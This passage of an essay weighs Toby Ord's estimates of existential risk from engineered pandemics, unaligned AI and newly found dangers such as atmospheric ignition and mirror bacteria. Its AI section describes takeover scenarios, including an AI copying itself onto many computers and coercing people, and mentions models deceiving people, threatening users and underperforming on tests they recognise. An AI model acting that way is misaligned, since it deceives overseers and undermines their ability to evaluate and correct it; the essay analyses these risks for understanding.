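The third method uses a pattern in past attacks. In terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about three times rarer. If that pattern continues all the way up, the fraction of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is:

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

If there is one attack of any size a year, and such an enormous attack has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. A similar calculation for biological weapons in war gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The table converts these annual risks to risks per century.

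| Source of the estimate | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 30 |
| 2008 survey (by 2100) | 1 in 50 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| War | 1 in 20,000 |

Adding the highest estimate for research to those for terrorism and war gives about 1 in 3,700, still less than a hundredth of Ord's figure.

The low results depend heavily on assumptions about the largest disasters, for which there is no data. The top of the second range implies 0.8 global pandemics a century from this research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 1 in 10,000 of those would be existential, a fraction they call somewhat arbitrary. If it were 1 in 24, the top of the range would equal Ord's estimate. The terrorism estimate has a similar weakness, because it extends the record of attacks with thousands of casualties to an attack about a million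 times larger. Of 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 caused any deaths, and they killed five people.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider these calculations conservative because historical data can't reflect the effect of biotechnology becoming cheaper and easier to use in the future. They also warn that the true risk could differ from their estimates by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks even the low estimates lack credible support. Ord may be right that the past is a poor guide here, but then no calculation supports his own figure.

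### From mass death to extinction

Thorstad's main objection is that Ord never explains how an engineered pandemic would go from killing many people to killing everyone or ending civilization for good. The study of dangerous research that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used has a worst case of 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord, discussing laboratory escapes, concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for germs that could cause a pandemic like that of 1918 "or worse". Thorstad accepts much of this, but a repeat of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe, and adding "or worse" doesn't show that an escape could cause one.

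He also argues that very few people would want to cause one. He cites a study in which Catherine Jefferson and colleagues call it a myth that terrorists seek mass casualties with biological weapons. They expect any real attack to use a second-rate germ and a crude method of release, and to kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios.

One reply to the objection about motive is that rare motives matter more as more people become able to engineer a pandemic. Suppose that one capable person in ten million would try to kill everyone (an invented figure). A thousand capable people would almost certainly include nobody like that, while a hundred million would include about ten. This at least partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show whether any of the ten would succeed.

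One reply to doubts that such an attack could succeed is that its designer could plan around the things that usually save people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone aiming at extinction would probably try to defeat medical treatment. That is a reasonable assumption about what an attacker would want, but Aum's failure with anthrax shows that an attacker may not be able to make the weapon they want.

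ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think the most plausible way for disease to contribute to extinction is in combination with other disasters. They describe a "wildfire" scenario, in which one or more diseases disrupt food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" scenario, in which a disease infects most of humanity before anyone shows symptoms. Both scenarios end in the collapse of civilization, so people who think recovery is likely will find them less persuasive as support for the 1 in 30 estimate.

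Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities, because a published list could help someone carry them out. He also accepted that readers shouldn't simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things. His caution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the missing details support a risk of 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

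### What Covid changed

Covid began just after Ord finished his book. It was never an existential risk, but it tested some of his assumptions about how people would respond to one. He had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity. In his 2024 update, Ord wrote that it did for a few months, but then people divided along the usual national and political lines. He had also thought highly of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control, but both fell short of his expectations. He had heard one explanation, that they were once good at managing such crises but lost the skill through decades without practice.

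Vaccine development went much better than Ord expected. New vaccines had usually taken a decade or more, and experts thought one for Covid would take at least two years, but several were ready within one. He sees this as an improvement in humanity's defences, because vaccines can end pandemics that spread too easily for changes in behaviour to stop.

Governments did much less to prepare for the next pandemic. Biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, and had planned how to make the money last, but the burst never came. Ord called spending on future defence disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States. Gain-of-function research also continued much as before, although he said credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory.

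### Whether AI makes it easier

In the same update, Ord warned that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could speed up the spread of dangerous skills. Researchers call the extra help a person gets from AI "uplift", and they have tried to measure it on computers and in laboratories.

AI does very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat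 experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had much longer. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

AI made much less difference in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

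The trial had so few successes that its results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range around that estimate included no benefit.

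Better chatbots are more likely to help novices if the failures came from bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models may well correct that, and the ones in the trial are now more than a year old. Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

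Forecasters have tried to turn such results into probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the virology test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

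Taken literally, the survey puts the risk at 1.5% a year, but the laboratory trial led other forecasters to lower their estimates slightly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. Once the forecasters knew the result, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without.

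AI companies also assess their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares later reports by developers. In one, the developer calls the help its model gives towards biological weapons "modest". In another, the developer says it has become "less clear" that a model falls below a higher danger threshold. These assessments may understate what the models can do, since a model that recognises a test may underperform on it. Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with the policy researcher Richard Moulange, says Anthropic found that each new generation of models helped biologists with doctorates more than the last.

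Company trials can be very small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared how well novices could plan a hypothetical attack using the company's new model and using an existing one. Reflection says that the result wasn't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

All of this evidence concerns the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is very far from an existential catastrophe. At 0.3% a year, there would be about 0.3 such epidemics in a century, and roughly one in nine would have to be existential to give Ord's 1 in 30. At 1.5% a year, one in 45 would be enough. AI could therefore reduce the share of epidemics that would have to be existential to give Ord's figure, but that doesn't supply what Thorstad says is missing.

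The experts in the first survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to trick and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. When Ord wrote his book, suppliers voluntarily screened about 80% of orders. In 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

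### Defences against unfamiliar diseases

Screening helps only if someone can recognise a dangerous order or customer. Even a vaccine developed within a year could arrive too late for a disease that spreads round the world in months. Ord and others therefore favour defences that work whatever the germ is. *The four pillars*, a 2025 plan, proposes protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. It estimates that the first three could be widely in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

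The most promising detection method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Ord thinks that if China had used it in 2019, doctors would have learned at once that they were dealing with a new relative of SARS. Laboratories could also test waste water or the air in airports for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common, perhaps before anyone feels ill. The plan's target is to notice any new germ at least a month before most of the world has caught it. For a disease that doubles every three days, laboratories would have to notice the germ by the time about 0.1% of people, or eight million, had caught it.

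Clean air would slow a disease even before anyone had detected it. Covid spread surprisingly little on aircraft, which Ord attributes largely to their filters and ventilation. Schools and offices could install similar systems, or use ultraviolet light that kills germs. Such measures require little effort from the public and also reduce colds and flu. Research on them is unlikely to help an attacker, unlike much other work on dangerous diseases.

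Some people would still have to go out to run power stations, waterworks and hospitals. The plan recommends elastomeric respirators for these workers. These reusable rubber masks cost less than $50, filter out at least 99% of particles and last more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy one both wore masks that filtered the air in both directions, at most 1 in 10,000 particles (1/100 × 1/100) would get through. Estimates of how many essential workers the United States would need to protect range from 12 million to 45 million. Forty million masks at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The plan's target of 30 million masks for under $500 million works out to less than $17 each.

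The masks work only if people wear them properly and have somewhere safe to take them off. Ord's account of how quickly unity broke down during Covid is a reason to doubt that people would wear them properly, though *The four pillars* predicts that they would take more care if infection meant almost certain death. Safe places would be much harder to provide if the germ survived in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might. Finland and Switzerland already have enough bomb shelters with biological protection for all their citizens, who together make up about 0.2% of the world's population. Those shelters would barely reduce the global death toll, but several million survivors could be enough to prevent extinction, if their food lasted until it was safe to come out.

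## Artificial intelligence

Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, more than half of his total for all causes. No AI system has come close to taking control of humanity's future, so he could not calculate the figure from past cases. He based it on his judgement of how likely people are to create AI more intelligent than humanity and what would happen if they did.

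### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control:

50% × 20% = 10%

Ord based the 50% largely on surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave about the same figure, though he also has a degree in computer science and has followed AI for a long time. He thought that anyone with a very different number should have to explain it.

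Ord's 20% estimate starts from the observation that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens to life on Earth. He attributes this to human intelligence, including the ability to communicate, work in teams and pass knowledge down the generations. By building something more intelligent, people would give up the advantage that put them in charge. This might not matter if the new system shared their values, but Ord says the researchers trying to ensure that it would find the problem extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. He therefore finds it hard to put the chance of success above 80%.

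The comparison is incomplete because people design, train and test AI systems before releasing them, and orangutans did none of this with humans. To address this, Ord uses an older argument that a system single-mindedly pursuing almost any goal has a reason to deceive people who might interfere and to take control from them, because this makes it more likely to succeed. Ord said he would be much less worried without this argument. He would also worry less about AI that only answered questions, provided nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

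Ord raised the possibility in the interview that nobody would switch on an AI system if its danger were obvious enough. He doubts that this offers much protection, since governments built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do. He also expects the evidence about AI to stay unclear, so that some developers put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who think the risk is small go ahead.

Much of the disagreement about the 20% comes from people starting with different probabilities. A sceptic may start near zero and ask for proof. Ord thinks a reasonable person should start between 5% and 95%, because nobody knows what such AI would be like and there is too little evidence to bring everyone to the same answer. He accepts that someone could reasonably put the total risk from AI at 2% instead of 10%, and says that a small amount of new evidence could justify a change of that size.

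### What "unaligned AI" covers

It is unclear which disasters the 1 in 10 estimate includes. Michael Aird, who compiled the database of risk estimates, listed five candidates. An AI system might not try to do what its operators want, or might try but make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve an operator who wants power or destruction. It might follow values that people profess but would reject on reflection. Or it might have no aims but still upset something important, such as the balance between nuclear powers.

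*The Precipice* focuses on AI that pursues its own goals and seizes control. Ord also mentions a gradual shift to a future run by AI, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but calls them "other threats". Aird couldn't tell whether Ord had included these in his 1 in 10 estimate for AI, thought them negligible, or didn't estimate them. If he didn't estimate them, his full estimate for AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

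Ord's calculation in the interview suggests a partial answer, because its second factor is the chance that humanity stops being in charge after more intelligent AI arrives. That could happen through a slow handover as well as a sudden one. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI is harder to classify, because a human would still be in charge. Ord might count that as a dystopia, under "other anthropogenic risks". He would presumably count a virus designed with AI's help under engineered pandemics.

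Researchers have discussed sudden takeover more than any other scenario. A highly capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and then alter the environment on a vast scale for its own purposes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that people could die out because the system was indifferent to their survival. It wouldn't need robots to start gaining power, because it could influence people, which is how individuals such as Hitler and Stalin gained most of their power. Ord imagines an AI system that copies itself onto millions of badly protected computers and pays, threatens or tempts people to do its physical work, until it has the power of a state.

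*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats AI-assisted weapons as a case of misuse, in which a human intends the harm and a capable model does what the human asks. Making AI more obedient would not help, because the model already does what it is told. Remedies include checking who the customers are, detecting harmful use and protecting models from theft.

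Humanity could also lose control gradually, without a hostile system or a malicious person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. Economies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

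Competition would drive the change. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI would soon have. Companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop. People might live comfortably for a long time while their share of economic power shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems made more profitable use of the same resources.

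Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they have plenty of political influence without working. But their countries still depend on other people's work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which nobody's work is needed. They point out that even the cruelest governments of the past relied on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that voters, who would still outnumber company owners, fail to redistribute the gains or to protect their own influence while they have it.

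AI companies are less likely to detect a gradual loss of control than the other two dangers, because no test of a single model can show whether an economy still needs people. Chin notes that the companies typically test whether their models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they have abilities that could lead to a sudden loss of control.

### Ord's update and the results of 2026

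In his 2024 update, Ord called the overall picture for AI "mixed" and gave no new numerical estimate. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat any opponent but had no information about human values. Language models had since overtaken them. These models learn from roughly a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another and what others think of it. Ord concluded that the difficulty had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care.

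Language models were also not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in Ord's book no longer applied directly. He expected people to build agents out of them, but hoped that developers might first make safe systems of other kinds, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents.

He thought competition had become worse because a race between a few specialised laboratories had turned into one between some of the world's largest companies, which understood the dangers less well. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users, including a journalist who had written about it. He thought the governance of AI had improved. Within 16 months, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes.

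Ord also suggested that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from what humans have written. They might know more subjects than any one person without surpassing the best person in each, unless developers found a new approach. AI has since gone well past that level in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. In October, the company released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers.

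The Navier–Stokes result also shows that developers now build large teams of agents. Ord's hope that the world might get the benefits of advanced AI before it had advanced agents now looks unlikely to be fulfilled.

Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that solving hard problems will lead to AI that surpasses people at everything. He thinks the great advances in science came from new concepts, and that nobody has explained how a system trained towards a fixed objective would get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares AI's current ability to improve parts of its own software with research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of the components of a cell but nobody has assembled them into one that sustains itself.

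This is a reason to doubt that superhuman AI is imminent, but Ord's estimate covers a whole century. Someone who expects another thirty years of difficulty could still put the first factor well above 50%. To illustrate, if it rose to nearly 100% while the second stayed at 20%, the risk from AI would be about 1 in 5. If Ord's other estimates stayed the same, his total for all causes would then rise from about 1 in 6 to a little over 1 in 4.

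The table repeats the calculation with the two ends of Ord's reasonable starting range for the second factor.

| Chance of losing control if AI surpasses humanity | Risk if such AI has a 50% chance of arriving | Risk if such AI is nearly certain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | about 5% |
| 20% (Ord) | 10% | about 20% |
| 95% | about 48% | about 95% |

Raising the first factor can at most double Ord's original figure, while raising the second from 5% to 95% multiplies the risk by 19. The two factors may also be linked, since there is less time to learn how to control AI if it arrives soon. However, AI that learns from human writing may be easier to align than the game-playing systems Ord had in mind.

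### Evidence about keeping control

Evidence on the second factor is scarcer. Ord thought that Microsoft's chatbot was simulating a persona who makes threats, not trying to take revenge. Microsoft curbed the behaviour, but only after releasing the system to the public. A system that hid what it was doing would be harder to correct. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that developers have already observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

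If the old argument about goals is right, we should expect AI systems to deceive people, since a system is more likely to finish its task if nobody interferes. But the ability to deceive people doesn't show that a system has power as a goal, and Vermeer doesn't estimate how often deception occurs.

Competition may also make AI harder to control. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman reports that researchers at Anthropic backed the warning and the company's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models, while OpenAI kept racing. These are only insiders' opinions, but they fit Ord's worry that competition would lead companies to take risks with safety.

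The absence of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring, because the 20% figure concerns AI more intelligent than humanity. If today's models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, their safety is very little evidence that more capable models will be safe.

### Arguments for a lower risk

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the comparison between species. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, but to remain under human control. In their view, human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, so a very capable system need not be powerful. They also list ways to control AI that don't depend on its sharing human values. Operators can audit and monitor a system, give it only the access it needs, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong.

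This is a strong objection to the way Ord moves from intelligence to power. An AI system with no money, equipment or access to other computers could do very little, however clever it was. But people give AI agents money and access because this makes the agents useful, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push companies to give them more. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly, which would give people time to correct mistakes.

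Narayanan and Kapoor distrust sudden changes of opinion in either direction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had drawn people to their view, since a single product is weak evidence about where AI is heading. They would probably say the same of a single proof, because they think success on tests is a poor guide to how much a system will change the economy. A long run of results is harder to dismiss than a single product or proof.

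Their argument also covers a shorter period than Ord's estimate, which runs to 2120. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, they compare their task with forecasting at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They reject the idea of a rapid jump to superintelligence and don't try to look further ahead. They could therefore be right about the next few decades without giving much reason to lower Ord's estimate.

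RAND's 2025 study examined the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the same Scientific American article. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

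They concluded that even an AI system that launched every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. They considered disease a more plausible threat, but a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They thought that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but that large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

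Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the necessary physical systems, human helpers who kept its actions hidden, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer calls this immensely difficult but doesn't rule it out, and he thinks someone might create AI that meets all four conditions by accident. The study therefore suggests that extinction would be harder to cause than many people assume, but it doesn't support the team's original hypothesis.

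Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied that loss of control would come first. A system that already ruled humanity could order people to build weapons or kill one another, and it could take as long as it needed. This would meet two of Vermeer's four conditions, control of physical systems and human help, but the system would still need a reason to seek human extinction or at least be indifferent to it.

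Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes outcomes in which humanity survives. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI would cause extinction, since a badly misaligned system might keep people alive as the most interesting things within its reach. He would still count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity would no longer decide its own future. RAND's findings therefore apply only to the part of the estimate that involves extinction.

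### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think 1 in 10 is far too low. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, they can't choose what goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system with goals even slightly different from ours would use the world's resources for those goals instead of keeping people alive. They think it could also defeat any attempt to stop it, so humanity would get no second chance.

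Their value for the second factor in Ord's calculation is close to 100%, compared with his 20%. Their value for the first depends on whether governments agree to the halt they want on building such systems. If they expected governments to agree, they could consistently put the risk this century well below 100%.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) divides the argument for existential risk from AI into three steps: an explosive growth in AI's intelligence, the arrival of superintelligence, and a lethal conflict of goals. He disputes all three using the record from 2023 to 2025, which does not include the mathematical results of 2026. Those results make the arrival of superintelligence more plausible, but they are not evidence about a superintelligent system's goals.

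The argument's weakest point is its confidence in the third link. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say training doesn't guarantee that an AI will have the goals its developers want. But training could still work, or fail in ways that leave people alive. Disaster is nearly certain only if every such outcome is very unlikely. Ord similarly argued in the interview that people who don't know what form AI will take can't justify estimating the risk at 90% any more than near zero.

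### What AI researchers think

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad. When asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

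Both averages are within Ord's range of 3% to 30%, but the question had no deadline, so they aren't estimates for a century. Another of the survey's questions was conditional on AI outperforming humans at every task, so it is closer to his second factor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents answered it with at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The other 62% must have given less than 10%, which is under half of Ord's 20%. Part of the gap may be because Ord also counts futures in which people survive but aren't in control.

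Critics object to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined his invitation because many questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and the rest might have answered differently. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it defended its methods in an *FAQ*.

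For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them to describe in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named problems of alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Of those surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

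The 3% shows that few researchers put existential risk first. O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, but it doesn't contradict the earlier survey. Someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Only about 5% of those invited completed the later survey, so it has the same problem with missing answers.

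Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard in 2026, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the researchers' mean. However, the question also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded, and people who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. Some leading figures in AI also give high estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither said that humanity could never recover, so their figures may include disasters that Ord would leave out.

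## Atmospheric ignition and mirror life as newly found risks

Writers imagined machines taking over the world long before anyone could build such machines, but other dangers have surprised even the scientists whose work might have caused them. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb began to worry that it might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be impossible. Eight decades later, biologists who had hoped to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules concluded that such bacteria might spread across the planet and kill much of the life on it. Their conclusion is still disputed.

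### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a stronger weapon that would use the heat of an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, as they do in the sun. Air and water also consist of light atoms, and Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes Teller's worry that hydrogen in them might fuse too. Each fusion would heat the atoms nearby, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

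Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "the ultimate catastrophe", in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Teller asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to do the calculation. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the question, recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

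Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The most worrying fuel was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose alarming assumptions, including one that nuclei reacted every time they touched. The main energy loss is radiation from hot electrons. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes instead of keeping the fire hot.

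Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature considered. But the ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. A ball of air would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain a substantial part of the energy, and heating it that far would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms.

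On the report's last page, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious. They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that the scientists would have stopped if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Its safety factor compares two amounts of energy and doesn't measure how likely the physicists were to have overlooked something.

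By the morning of the test, 16 July 1945, the fear had become mostly a joke. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. But the flash was so bright and lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts before the test. Teller was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

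Wiblin and colleagues say that, as far as anyone knows, nobody told the president. A few scientists therefore accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

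### The mistake at Castle Bravo

American weapons scientists got another calculation wrong on 1 March 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected the test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a much larger blast. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

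Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, an error larger than the lowest safety factor in the ignition report. The comparison is a little unfair to Konopinski and his colleagues, who assumed that nitrogen reacted as readily as it plausibly could, while the bomb's designers assumed that lithium-7 did nothing. An error about nitrogen would therefore probably have meant that the danger was lower than calculated. Still, Castle Bravo shows that expert physicists could leave out a reaction that mattered, and the 1946 report had no real protection against that kind of mistake. The bomb's designers could correct their figures after the test, but nobody would have survived to do so if the atmosphere had ignited in 1945.

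### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists today, and only a laboratory could produce one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

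On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like an ordinary one. It would be dangerous because other organisms detect and attack bacteria using molecules that fit particular shapes, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of these defences would fail against mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It might not detect mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Because this advantage would not depend on the host, the same bacterium might infect people, animals and plants.

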